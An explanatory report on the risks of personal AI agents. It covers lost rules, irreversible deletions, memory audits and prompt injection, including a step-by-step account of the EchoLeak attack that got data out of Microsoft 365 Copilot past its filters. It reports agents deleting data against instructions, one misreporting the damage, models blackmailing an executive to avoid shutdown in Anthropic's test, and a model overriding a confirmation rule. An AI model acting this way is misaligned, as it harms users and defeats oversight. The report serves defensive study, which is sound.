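After the incident, Yue's agent told her that it had saved her instruction as a hard rule. It wrote the rule to a file called MEMORY.md, whose contents effectively survive compaction, according to Tom's Hardware. A maintainer of OpenClaw also recommends putting lasting rules in files in VelvetShark's *OpenClaw memory masterclass*, because instructions typed in the chat don't survive. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes how the programming agent Claude Code also uses files to carry standing instructions from one session to the next.

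A file helps only if the software gives its contents to the model again after each compaction. Chen compared the same rules in different places. Compaction caused no additional violations when a rule was in the system message, a block of instructions that the software preserved in full. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was an ordinary instruction from the user, and by 45 points when it was a memory entry in the part of the conversation that the software compacts. So a user who asks an assistant to "remember this" can't tell from the reply whether the rule will survive compaction.

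Agent makers could spare users this problem. Wang and colleagues had a small second model copy any rules from each user message into a separate list and attach that list to every summary. The list retained over 90 percent of the rules. In tests of whether a model then followed the rules, compliance rose from about 54 percent to between 93 and 96 percent. Chen used a similar method, reinserting the rule after each compaction, which brought violations back to zero in the main tests.

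But the rule is still only text that the model may or may not follow. As the OpenClaw maintainer puts it, "Prompts aren't enforcement." In the inbox experiment, Wang and colleagues also tried repeating the rule in the first message after compaction. This reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13, but in those 13 the model deleted email even though it had just received the rule.

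Enforcement means that another program checks the action, regardless of what is in the model's context. If Yue had given her agent a login that could only read mail, each attempt to delete a message would have produced an error. Compaction can't remove such a limit, because the limit isn't stored in the context. Gmail lets users grant outside programs read-only access, which is enough for an agent that only has to suggest deletions. It also has an intermediate level that lets a program move mail to the trash but not delete it permanently.

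Software can also hold each deletion until the user approves it, although people who see too many requests start to approve them by reflex, as Meta's executives feared with Muse. A limit works only if the agent can't get around it. Yue's agent could run commands on her computer, so if one login had been restricted but another with wider rights was saved there, the agent might have used the second. It is safer for the mail provider to enforce the limit, because the agent can't change the provider's software. This also protects against outsiders who hide instructions for the agent in an email.

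### What makes a loss permanent

An action is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state with an amount of time, effort or money the user would accept. This depends less on the action than on the system it is taken in. For example, a delete command is a nuisance if the account keeps deleted mail for a month, but a disaster if the account keeps none.

An earlier case shows how hard it can be to know which of these has happened. Windows Central writes that in 2025 a programming agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's code base and then hid what it had done. The customer, a software investor named Jason Lemkin, said instead that the agent deleted a live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. He was building an app with the agent that July and had told it to make no further changes. After the deletion, the agent told him that he could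 not restore the data, but he tried the restore function and it worked.

If he had believed the agent, he might have spent weeks rebuilding by hand records that took minutes to restore. An agent's report of the damage it caused is also generated text, and it may overstate or understate the loss. Users should first stop the agent, because it may overwrite what they are trying to recover. They should then check the trash folder, version history and backups themselves before accepting that something is gone.

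For the actions that a personal agent most often takes, the options look like this:

| Action | What can reverse it | When that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Archiving an email | Moving it back to the inbox | The user never notices that it has gone |
| Moving an email to the trash | Restoring it from there | The provider has emptied the trash |
| Deleting or overwriting a file for good | A backup | The backup is too old, or the agent deleted it too |
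| Sending an email | Cancelling it during a short delay | The delay has passed |
| Paying someone | A refund, or a claim through the bank | The recipient refuses or has disappeared |
| Telling someone an address | Nothing | |

These safeguards reduce the harm an agent does when it disobeys, but they don't make it more obedient. With a daily backup, the user loses at most a day's changes and the time it takes to restore the rest. The backup only works if the agent can't reach it. A folder that automatically copies every change to a second computer doesn't count, because it copies deletions too.

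An undo function helps only users who notice the loss before its time limit expires. Suppose an agent trashes 500 emails on 23 February, including one with a tax document. A user who is watching, as Yue was, may need half an hour to restore them all. A user who first looks for the tax document in April will find that Gmail has erased it. People who rely more on an agent to read their mail are less likely to notice that something is missing.

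A delay before the action avoids this problem, at least for users who look at their messages. The agent could send the user a list of the emails it intends to delete, and the software could delete them a day later unless the user objects. Clearing out old mail is almost never urgent. A speed limit would also have helped Yue. Few people want to delete more than, say, 20 emails a minute without looking at them, so the software could pause at that point and ask the user.

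Delays are a problem for some tasks, such as buying a concert ticket, and some users want a message permanently deleted, not kept in a trash folder. Still, based on the table, an agent could archive mail without asking, move mail to the trash and notify the user afterwards, and ask for approval only before making payments, messaging other people or permanently deleting anything.

### Whether a model would harm its user deliberately

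When Yue asked her agent what had happened, it admitted that it had violated her instruction, told her "You're right to be upset" and apologised. This reply is poor evidence of what caused the deletions, because language models readily apologise when someone complains. The deletions can be explained without assuming that the agent meant to act against Yue. Chen's experiments suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the model carried on with its task after losing the rule that restrained it.

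The year before, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) had tested whether a model would threaten someone without being told to. The researchers invented a company, gave a model control of an email account there, including the ability to send messages, and set it the goal of promoting American industry. From the emails, the model could learn that an executive planned to shut it down at five o'clock that afternoon and replace it with a system that had a different goal. It could also learn that the same executive was having an affair.

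The researchers ran the scenario on 16 models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. In a typical run, the model wrote to the executive and threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, the blackmail stopped.

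The scenario was contrived, as many critics said. The researchers had put the affair and the shutdown next to each other in a small set of emails and removed the milder options, so that blackmail was the obvious next step. A model trained on a lot of fiction may simply have continued the story as expected. Anthropic conceded much of this and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. It replied that the test was meant to find out whether models would resort to blackmail at all, and that many of them had acknowledged in their reasoning that blackmail was wrong before they went ahead.

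Claude Opus 4 sometimes wrote in its reasoning whether it thought the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs in which it called the situation real, and in under 7 percent of those in which it called it a test. That is the opposite of what one would expect if it had only been playing along with an obvious fiction, though what a model writes about its beliefs may not reflect what drives its behaviour. The percentages don't measure how often an ordinary user would meet such behaviour, since few people's inboxes contain both a plan to shut down their assistant and the means to prevent it.

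The researchers also added an instruction not to use personal information as leverage. Blackmail became less frequent but did not stop, much as repeating Yue's rule reduced the deletions without ending them. Limits in software don't depend on the model's motive. For example, an agent that can read its user's mail but not send any cannot email a threat.

Those models are now old. Anthropic described a problem much closer to Yue's in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report it published with the model in February 2026. In programming and computer tasks, the model was at times too eager and took risky actions without asking the user's permission.

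## EchoLeak: outsiders' text that turns an assistant against its user

Nobody had attacked Robb's agent or Yue's, but outsiders can also make an assistant harm its user. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, a security firm, showed this with a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is the assistant in Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, and it answers questions from a worker's own emails and files. A stranger who sent the worker a single email could make Copilot send out data it could read. The worker didn't have to click on anything, so security researchers call the attack "zero-click".

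EchoLeak was a prompt injection, an attack in which an assistant treats an outsider's text as an instruction. Such attacks are possible because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's question and any emails the assistant has looked up as one stretch of text, and has no reliable way to tell which parts it should obey. Programmers can prevent a similar attack on databases by keeping commands separate from data. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, point out that this doesn't work for language models, because ordinary language has no fixed structure for software to check.

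An assistant also cannot ignore every instruction it finds in an email. If a user says "do what my landlord is asking for", the assistant has to follow an outsider's instructions.

### How the email got data out

The case study by Reddy and Gujral describes the attack in these steps:

1. The attacker emails an employee. The text reads like an ordinary business request to the recipient, so Microsoft's filter for injected instructions lets it through.
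2. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches the employee's mail and files, and the attacker's email is among the material it retrieves.
3. The model follows the instructions in the email. It picks out sensitive details from the rest of the material and writes them into a web address in its answer.
4. The program that displays the answer tries to load a picture from that address. The request for the picture carries the details to the attacker.

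Microsoft had safeguards at the last two steps as well. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them. The program also loaded pictures only from websites that Microsoft had approved, but one approved address belonged to a Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, and the attack went through that. The email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so the user would have seen at most a broken image.

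Copilot couldn't send emails by itself, so anyone who checked its permissions might reasonably have concluded that it had no way to pass data to a stranger.

### What Microsoft fixed, and whether anyone was harmed

Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft privately. Microsoft began repairs in the spring and finished them in May 2025. It made them on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June. Microsoft classified it as "critical", according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw's severity score was 9.3 out of 10.

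According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips pictures and the overlooked type of link from incoming outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to exclude outside messages from the material Copilot uses in certain situations. These changes closed the route Aim Security found, but they did not enable the model to distinguish a stranger's request from its user's.

No customer is known to have lost data. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported no evidence of malicious use. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reported Microsoft's stronger claim that bad actors did not access sensitive user data. Microsoft was in a good position to check, at least for the version of the attack that Aim Security demonstrated, because the stolen data would have passed through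 Microsoft's Teams service.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, but it was a demonstration by researchers on a real product, and it has no documented victims. They write that earlier prompt injections had not led to any confirmed breach either. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, noted that the same basic attack had already turned up in a dozen products, but that count doesn't show how many people lost data.

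The zero applies to mid-2025 and may well be out of date, because there appears to be no public count of users harmed by prompt injection since then. It could also have been too low at the time. Someone whose assistant leaks a document through a broken image has no reason to report anything, and if someone else is later found to have the document, a stolen password is the more obvious explanation. Still, no documented case supports a claim that this kind of theft is common among ordinary users.

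### What each link in the chain makes possible

EchoLeak needed four things: an outsider's text had to reach the model, the model had to mistake that text for an instruction, the model had to have access to private data, and there had to be a way to send that data out. Willison's "lethal trifecta" consists of the first, third and fourth. He leaves out the model's mistake, presumably because no designer can count on preventing it.

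Removing any one link would have stopped EchoLeak. A personal agent can do more than Copilot could, however, so some harms remain possible after the theft is not:

| Link removed | Harm that disappears | Harm that remains | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' text never reaches the model | Everything an injection can do | The agent's own mistakes | Help with incoming mail and web pages |
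| The model always recognises whose instruction it is reading | Everything an injection can do | The agent's own mistakes, and lies in outsiders' text that it believes | Nothing, but no developer can guarantee this |
| The agent can't read private data | Theft of that data | Unwanted purchases, deletions or messages | Answers that draw on the user's own mail and files |
| Nothing the agent produces can reach an outsider | Theft of data, and messages in the user's name | Deletions and false answers to the user | Sending, booking and buying |

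An injected instruction could tell an agent to empty its user's photo archive. The agent would need permission to delete the photos, but it wouldn't need to be able to open them or send data to the attacker. A checklist based on Willison's three conditions should therefore also include the power to change or destroy things.

The last link, the ability to send data out, is also the hardest to remove completely. Blocking an agent's email isn't enough if it can open web pages, because a page's URL can carry data, as an image's URL did in EchoLeak. Data can also leak without an attacker. Muse gave away Robb's address in an ordinary reply to a buyer, and an assistant can include a remembered detail in an email to someone who shouldn't have it.

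EchoLeak mainly threatened company secrets, because Copilot is a workplace product. In a personal agent, the same four links would expose bank letters, test results and private messages, and the user would bear the loss.

### How often attacks succeed now

Much of the evidence comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses and runs public competitions in which people try to hijack agents with injected text. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one of these competitions in a paper whose authors include staff of OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. Gray Swan then built a benchmark from the attacks that worked on several models. The version Anthropic used in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The attacks are meant to make an agent steal private data, destroy data,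 damage a system or move money.

A single attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1 percent of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Over the same number of attempts, the chance was 4.8 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 9.2 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. Most of the other companies' models were between 24 and 53 percent. Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic chose to publish them. The Claude models ran without their special filters against injection, while the others ran as their makers offer them to the public, including any protections.

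These rates can also rise without any change to the model. When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a rate of 2.0 percent after 15 attempts. The September figure for the same model is more than twice as high, probably because Gray Swan had since added nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

The benchmark also reuses attacks that people wrote for other models. Anthropic leaves out models that were targets in the competitions, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than its rivals. This makes the comparison fairer, but a determined attacker would tailor the attack. Gray Swan's program Shade comes closer to such an attacker. It learned to attack 40 programming scenarios by practising on earlier Claude models, and then had 200 attempts per scenario against newer ones. Anthropic reports the results with and without a filter that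 inspects incoming text for injected instructions. For models that reason before they answer, they were:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no filter | Scenarios breached, no filter | Attempts that succeeded, with filter | Scenarios breached, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

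Fable 5.1 is Anthropic's most resistant model on the Gray Swan benchmark but the least resistant of these three against Shade. A user who saw only one result would be badly misled about how safe the model is.

Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive because real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up the agent, and repeated attempts are more likely to be noticed. These points suggest that the success rate for a stranger's first email is well below 9 percent. But Shade practised on older models and did not adapt to the ones in the table, so an attacker who could experiment on the current model might do better.

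### From one attempt to many

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and no attempt affects the chances of another, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For Fable 5.1 with the filter, *p* is 0.0205. Ten attempts give 1 − 0.9795¹⁰, or about 19 percent, and 200 attempts give about 98 percent.

Shade actually breached 18 of the 40 scenarios, or 45 percent. It made 8,000 attempts and succeeded in about 164, all in those 18 scenarios. It failed all 200 attempts in each of the other 22. The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, so it overstates the average risk when some targets are much weaker than others. Users still can't take much comfort from this, because nobody can tell from the outside whether their own agent resembles one of the 18 or one of the 22.

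An attacker can also target many people at once, since, as Anthropic points out, the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. If a message had a 0.1 percent chance of hijacking an agent and 100,000 agents read it, it would hijack 100 of them on average, whether or not the outcomes were independent. But since many of the agents would run on the same model, their outcomes would probably be correlated, and the message might well hijack thousands of them or none.

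### Where agents are weakest, and what developers publish

Agents are most vulnerable when they operate a computer by looking at its screen and clicking. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks through the screen on Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1 percent of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3 percent in programming and none when the agent used other software tools directly. The gap was much larger earlier in the year for Claude Opus 4.6. According to the technology news site VentureBeat's report on the model's February system card, a single attack through the screen succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with safeguards. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a programming test.

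The Decoder reported a much better result for Opus 5, with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios in which the agent used a web browser. It wrote that Opus 5 "may have solved" injection in browsers, but one perfect score doesn't refute OpenAI's December 2025 admission that the problem might never be fully solved. For the browser test in the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic generated the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 and then used them on newer models, and some still succeeded when the added safeguards were off.

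Progress has continued since, including in cheaper models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's leading models against attackers who adapt. It did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, again mostly when it worked through the screen.

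Much more is public about how Anthropic's models handle injection attacks than about how its competitors' models do. In a comparison from spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic had published injection results for four kinds of use and showed how attack success rates rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI had published a single score, for known attacks on connectors, and Google had published none. Meta had no system card for a closed model, and the only injection test listed for its open models was AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks created by outside researchers in 2024. A good score on attacks that old is weak evidence about an agent that reads strangers' messages in late 2026. The comparison predates Muse and Dots. Anyone choosing between such agents would want to know how often attacks succeed on the finished product, with its filters and permissions, and after more than one attempt.

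### Training, filters and approval

Developers train models on examples of injected instructions and reward them for carrying on with the user's task. This protects every product that uses the model and doesn't interrupt anyone. However, the model may also learn to ignore instructions it should have followed, such as those in the landlord's email. It is hard to measure how many fewer tasks the model completes as a result, because a developer would have to train the same model with and without the attacks and compare the results.

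Filters are separate programs that inspect incoming text or outgoing actions. In the Shade test, the filter on incoming text reduced successful attempts against Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters. Anthropic had reported a similar effect for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, used in a browser, where improved safeguards lowered the success rate from 8.0 to 1.4 percent against an attacker with 100 attempts per environment. But EchoLeak got past Microsoft's filter with an email in polite business English, and a filter strict enough to stop every such email would also stop many legitimate ones.

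Filters for injections can also interrupt much of an assistant's legitimate work. AgentDojo tested defences in 2024 on OpenAI's GPT-4o. With no attack under way, the assistant completed about 69 percent of its tasks without a filter and about 41 percent with one. The filter reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from about 58 to 8 percent. Filters have improved a great deal since then, so the drop in completed tasks should not be assumed for current ones. The Shade results count only the attacks that the newer filter stopped, so they don't show how much legitimate work, if any, it interrupted.

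A filter can flag a request without ending the task. Anthropic has other filters, for dangerous requests about hacking and biology, which can pass a request to an older, less capable model so that the user still gets an answer. On the Gray Swan benchmark, they did this in 23 percent of Fable 5.1's runs, including about half of the programming runs. The rate should be much lower in everyday use, where attempted break-ins are rarer.

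Asking the user to confirm an action stops an attacker only if there is an action to confirm. EchoLeak involved none, because Copilot only answered a question and the program loaded a picture. Confirmation is better suited to payments, deletions and outgoing messages. If the user answers promptly, it adds a few seconds and the task still gets done, but an agent meant to work overnight will wait until morning. The prompt also has to show the details that matter, such as an email's full address and text. A user who sees only "Send email?" has little chance of noticing that an injected instruction has changed the recipient.

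The software has to enforce the confirmation, as it should have done for Yue. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes a test in which the model received a reminder that deleting data required the user's explicit confirmation in the current turn. The model quoted the reminder in its reasoning, decided that an earlier request to "clean up the batch" was enough, and deleted 120 jobs. The model broke this written rule with no attacker involved, so an outsider may also be able to persuade a model to break one.

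Claude Code now combines two of these defences by default. One filter inspects what the agent reads and another blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. Users no longer have to answer most approval requests, but the program that now decides for them can, like the agent, make mistakes.

### Keeping instructions and data apart

The remaining approach is to limit what outsiders' text can do, whether or not the model follows instructions in it. Reddy and Gujral suggest a mild version, in which the assistant marks outside text and tells the model not to follow instructions in it. That helps, but it still depends on the model following that rule.

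*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a design from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich that goes further. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the plumber's invoice in their email and pay it. One model, which sees the request but not the email, writes a short program to find the plumber's latest message, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. A second model reads the message and extracts the two values, but has no access to tools. Ordinary software then runs the program and tracks where each value came from.

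A hidden instruction in the message to forward the user's mail has no effect, because the second model can't send anything and the program has no step that forwards mail. An attacker could still supply a false account number. But the software tracks that the number came from an email, so a rule can require the user's approval before money goes to an account that an outsider named. The protection depends on someone writing good rules.

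CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system, a loss of about one in twelve of the tasks the agent could otherwise do. Both the benchmark and the models are old, and the loss with current models could be smaller or larger. It is probably greatest when the agent can't plan its steps before reading the outsider's text. With the landlord's email, for example, the first model would have to write a program for a request it isn't allowed to see. An agent could leave such tasks to its user, or do them without access to anything whose loss would seriously harm the user.

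## The audit of five assistants' memories: what is stored, shown and deleted

Users need to know what an assistant already has access to before they can decide what it may safely do. The settings list its connected accounts, but its memory is harder to check because the assistant writes most of it, few users read it, and the page that displays it may leave things out.

Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested the memories of five assistants: ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude and the companion chatbot Replika. They told each assistant about invented people and compared what it displayed with what it revealed when asked. Then they deleted everything and asked again.

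### What ChatGPT saves about real people

Invented people can't show what real users' memories contain, but *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the ChatGPT histories of 80 real users, who had requested their data under EU data protection law and donated it. The histories held 2,050 saved memories. In conversations that produced at least one memory, ChatGPT saved something in response to about one message in eleven.

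Only 4 percent of the memories followed a request with a word such as "remember", "store" or "save". ChatGPT created the other 96 percent without such a request. A search for these words misses requests like "keep this in mind", so the share created unasked may be a little lower than 96 percent, but users clearly requested very few of the memories.

Twenty-eight percent of the memories contained personal data as EU law defines it, and 7 percent contained data in the categories that the law protects most strictly, such as health, religion and sexual orientation. ChatGPT had saved at least one health detail for 35 percent of the participants, although OpenAI's policy is that it should not save such details unless the user asks. These percentages are approximate because the researchers used the model GPT-4o to label the memories, and it agreed with human annotators only 74 percent of the time.

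About half of the memories described the user's state of mind. One recorded that the user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions". Legal lists of sensitive data might not cover that sentence, but most people wouldn't want an employer to read it.

Most memories were accurate, according to a model that compared them with the conversations. It classified 77 percent as repeating or summarising what the user had said and 14 percent as following logically from it. It found weak or no support for the other 9 percent, in some cases only because it had no access to a file the user had uploaded. One participant asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. That guess is harmless, but if a user asked about a friend's illness, the same reasoning would record the illness as the user's own.

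Dash and colleagues studied regular users with at least 100 conversations each, and those who had memories averaged about 32. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, examined 1,200 donated histories and found memories in 766 of them, with an average of 16. Typical users may therefore have fewer memories stored than the people in the Dash study. Garimella's own stored memories include his spouse's name, his child's age and his medications.

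### Two invented users with unusual lives

A donated history shows which memories ChatGPT recorded, but not whether it could also use other information. To find that out, a tester has to know everything the user told the assistant. Jarin and colleagues therefore invented two users and gave each 83 attributes in 11 categories, including names, passport numbers, income, illnesses, divorce and drug use.

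The researchers chose unusual values so that they could tell whether an assistant was remembering or guessing. An assistant could guess that a user's favourite food is pizza, but if it names a young adult's rare chronic illness and gives the right date of surgery, it almost certainly has the information from that account. The researchers used a model to generate rare but plausible values, then used GPT-2, an older language model, to check that these values were less predictable than common alternatives.

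This works well for names, numbers and diagnoses, but less well for gender, marital status or the number of children, which have so few possible values that an assistant that guesses will sometimes be right. The experiment didn't include accounts with no history, which would have shown how often that happens.

Over about 13 conversations per persona, the simulated user asked for help with emails, budgets or health questions and mentioned the persona's attributes along the way, without asking the assistant to remember them. The researchers then checked for each attribute by reading the assistant's memory page, asking it "What do you remember about me?", and asking about every attribute separately. They also tried to extract attributes by pressing for an urgent answer, claiming to be the account's owner, or setting a task that required the information.

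The audit took about 3,800 sessions and 400 hours of automated browsing in June and July 2026. All the accounts were free and used default settings.

### What users could see

For the main comparison, the researchers deleted the chat history and kept the separate long-term memory. The table shows how many of the 83 attributes they found in each place. The last column comes from a second set of accounts, which received the same information in pasted text containing words such as "remember".

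| Assistant | On the memory page | Asked "What do you remember about me?" | Asked about each attribute | Found in any of the three | Found in any, after pasted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 26 | 59 | 67 | 70 |
| Gemini | 0 | 14 | 25 | 28 | 37 |
| Copilot | 0 | 15 | 29 | 33 | 54 |
| Claude | 21 | 5 | 21 | 26 | 39 |
| Replika | 32 | 35 | 40 | 49 | 39 |

Jarin and colleagues found that the memory pages showed an average of 17 of the 83 attributes, while separate questions to the assistants brought out 35. A user who relied on the page would have seen about half of what the assistant could tell them. The paper reports this gap as about 20 percent, which makes it sound smaller than it is because the figure is a share of all 83 attributes.

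The assistants also varied widely around the average. Claude's page showed as many attributes as the assistant revealed when questioned separately. Gemini's and Copilot's pages showed none, so their users had no reason to think there was anything to delete. Claude stored the fewest attributes overall, but these included every financial one, so storing less doesn't necessarily make a memory harmless.

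OpenAI partly admits to the gap. The guide site AI Toolbox, which checked OpenAI's help pages in September, reports that the memory summary doesn't necessarily include every detail ChatGPT can use. Alternatively, deleted chats may have continued to inform the answers. Either way, users could not see the information, so they could not correct or delete it.

An assistant may leave things out when asked what it remembers, so users still need a page that shows everything it stores. When the researchers asked Claude, it listed 5 attributes, although its own page showed 21. The answer also depends on how the user asks, so a denial is weak evidence that the assistant has forgotten something. Copilot denied having a user's date of birth when asked directly, then disclosed it in response to one of the manipulative prompts. With the chat history still in place, Replika never gave the user's legal name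 in answer to a plain question, but did so 75 percent of the time under pressure.

Scoring errors are unlikely to explain these results. GPT-4.1 compared each answer with the true value, and it was right on 99 percent of 500 answers that two people had also labelled. A bigger problem is that the study used only two personas. Both told the assistant far more about themselves in 13 conversations than most people would, and a third might have produced quite different counts. The products also change quickly. The study dropped Meta AI and Perplexity because their long-term memory was removed while it was under way, and Muse and Dots had not yet launched.

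### Pasted text that contains the word "remember"

People often paste an email into an assistant and ask for a shorter version. If the email contains a line such as "remember that my surgery is on the 14th", the assistant may take it as a request to save the date. Prompt injection exploits the same weakness deliberately. An attacker could plant a false memory by putting a similar line in a document the user is likely to paste.

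In the audit, Copilot stored 33 attributes from ordinary conversation and 54 from pasted text. Claude's count rose from 26 to 39 and Gemini's from 28 to 37. Claude stored half of the identifiers, such as names and phone numbers, from pasted text, but had stored none from conversation. Gemini stored every attribute that the researchers classed as a sensitive event, such as divorce or bankruptcy, from pasted text, and had also stored none of these from conversation. ChatGPT's count for conversation was already near the maximum, so it could not rise much. Replika's count fell from 49 to 39, although the average across the five assistants rose.

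The assistants may have stored more from the pasted text partly because of its format, and not only because it contained the word "remember". It put many details into a single block, whereas the ordinary conversations spread them over 10 to 14 exchanges. The researchers did not paste the same text without the trigger words, which would have separated the two effects. A smaller test on 12 attributes suggests that the format matters, because most assistants stored more from pasted text than from users who asked them to remember one item at a time.

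The cause matters little to users. Someone who pastes a letter wants help with it, so an assistant could ask before saving anything from text the user did not write in the chat.

### What remained after deletion

Next, the researchers deleted both the chats and the saved memories, following each company's instructions where the controls allowed it, and waited 48 hours. The table shows how often a direct question about an attribute still produced the right answer. "Before" means only the chat history had been deleted. These rates are lower than the counts above suggest because those counts treat an attribute as stored if the assistant revealed it even once in several attempts.

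| Assistant | Ordinary conversation, before | After deletion | Pasted text, before | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% | about 21% | 17.8% |

All five assistants still disclosed something. Claude's 0.6 percent could come from a few lucky guesses or errors by the judging model. But guessing can't explain ChatGPT's answers, which included a user's ulcerative colitis, estrangement from their parents and approval for an American work visa. Replika disclosed self-harm and, in the accounts with pasted text, suicidal thoughts.

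Copilot's results are the strangest. Deletion had almost no effect on one set of accounts and removed nearly everything from the other, although the product and procedure were the same. Microsoft's systems may have taken longer than 48 hours to process some deletions. The audit is good evidence that deletion can fail, but it used only two personas, so users can't estimate from it how likely deletion is to fail for them.

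OpenAI's instructions suggest how information might remain after a user tries to delete it. OpenAI says that to make ChatGPT forget a fact, a user must remove it from the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. Deletion can take time, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. OpenAI also warns on another help page that turning off saved memory does not delete anything ChatGPT has already remembered. The researchers cleared the chats and saved memories, but a summary that the system had written from them may have remained.

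Copies of this kind are a known problem in memory systems. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, examines how a memory system's design affects what an attacker can extract and what deletion removes. According to Agentic Up's blog summary of the work, *Your AI agent's memory is a privacy risk*, deleting the source left recoverable copies about 20 percent of the time. Condensing conversations into key facts made extraction much harder but also created the copies.

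Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, gave 15 people a chat program with standard memory controls and asked them to suppose they didn't want it to keep something they had just told it. Only three found the memory page on their own. Seven asked the chatbot to forget, and two deleted the conversation. One participant then checked by asking whether the chatbot could still recall the information. The audit shows that this test can miss information the assistant still has.

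### From a health remark to a lost job

A stored fact causes harm only when someone uses it or passes it on. Jarin and colleagues tested one way this can happen by connecting Gemini to email. They counted a leak when the recipient received an attribute that nobody had mentioned in the current conversation, since it could only have come from memory.

Gemini leaked attributes at a rate of 31.9 percent, and it sent 59 of the 83 attributes at least once. Those 59 included the user's home address, mother's maiden name, operation after a miscarriage, and heavy drinking with blackouts. Identifiers such as passport numbers leaked at a rate of only 10 percent.

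The researchers called the test a proof of concept, so the result doesn't mean that a third of Gemini's ordinary emails leak private facts. The prompts represented cases in which an attacker or an unlucky wording triggers the disclosure. The researchers also used accounts that had received pasted text, and Gemini stored more from such text. The other assistants didn't send the emails by themselves during the experiments, so how they would compare is unknown.

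Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, tested how models use remembered personal facts when nobody is trying to extract them. They invented 10 people with an average of 147 facts each, put the facts into a model's context as memories, and asked it to write messages to recipients such as a landlord, a doctor or a loan officer. For each message, some facts were necessary and others didn't fit the setting, in Nissenbaum's sense. GPT-5 assigned these labels while imitating people with strict, moderate and relaxed attitudes to privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three personas agreed.

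One model wrote to a financial aid office about a change in circumstances and included the date on which the user's doctor had raised the dose of a blood pressure drug. In other messages, a loan officer learned how much weight the user had lost, a landlord learned that the user's nursing licence had been suspended, and a human resources department received the file number of a divorce case.

The benchmark counts a fact as leaked if the model reveals it even once in a setting where it doesn't belong. With five attempts at each message, the share of facts leaked ranged from 15 percent for GPT-4o to 69 percent for Qwen-3 32B, with GPT-5 at 25 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 at 44 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 46 percent. GPT-4o leaked the least, but it also included only 44 percent of the facts that the messages needed, compared with 57 percent for GPT-5.

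Testing a single message understates the risk of regular use. With one attempt per message, GPT-5 had leaked 0.1 percent of the facts after one task and 9.6 percent after 40, or roughly 14 of a person's 147 facts. Small chances of a leak add up over many messages, as they do over repeated attacks. The measured share can only rise with use, and so can a real user's exposure, because later messages don't take back earlier ones.

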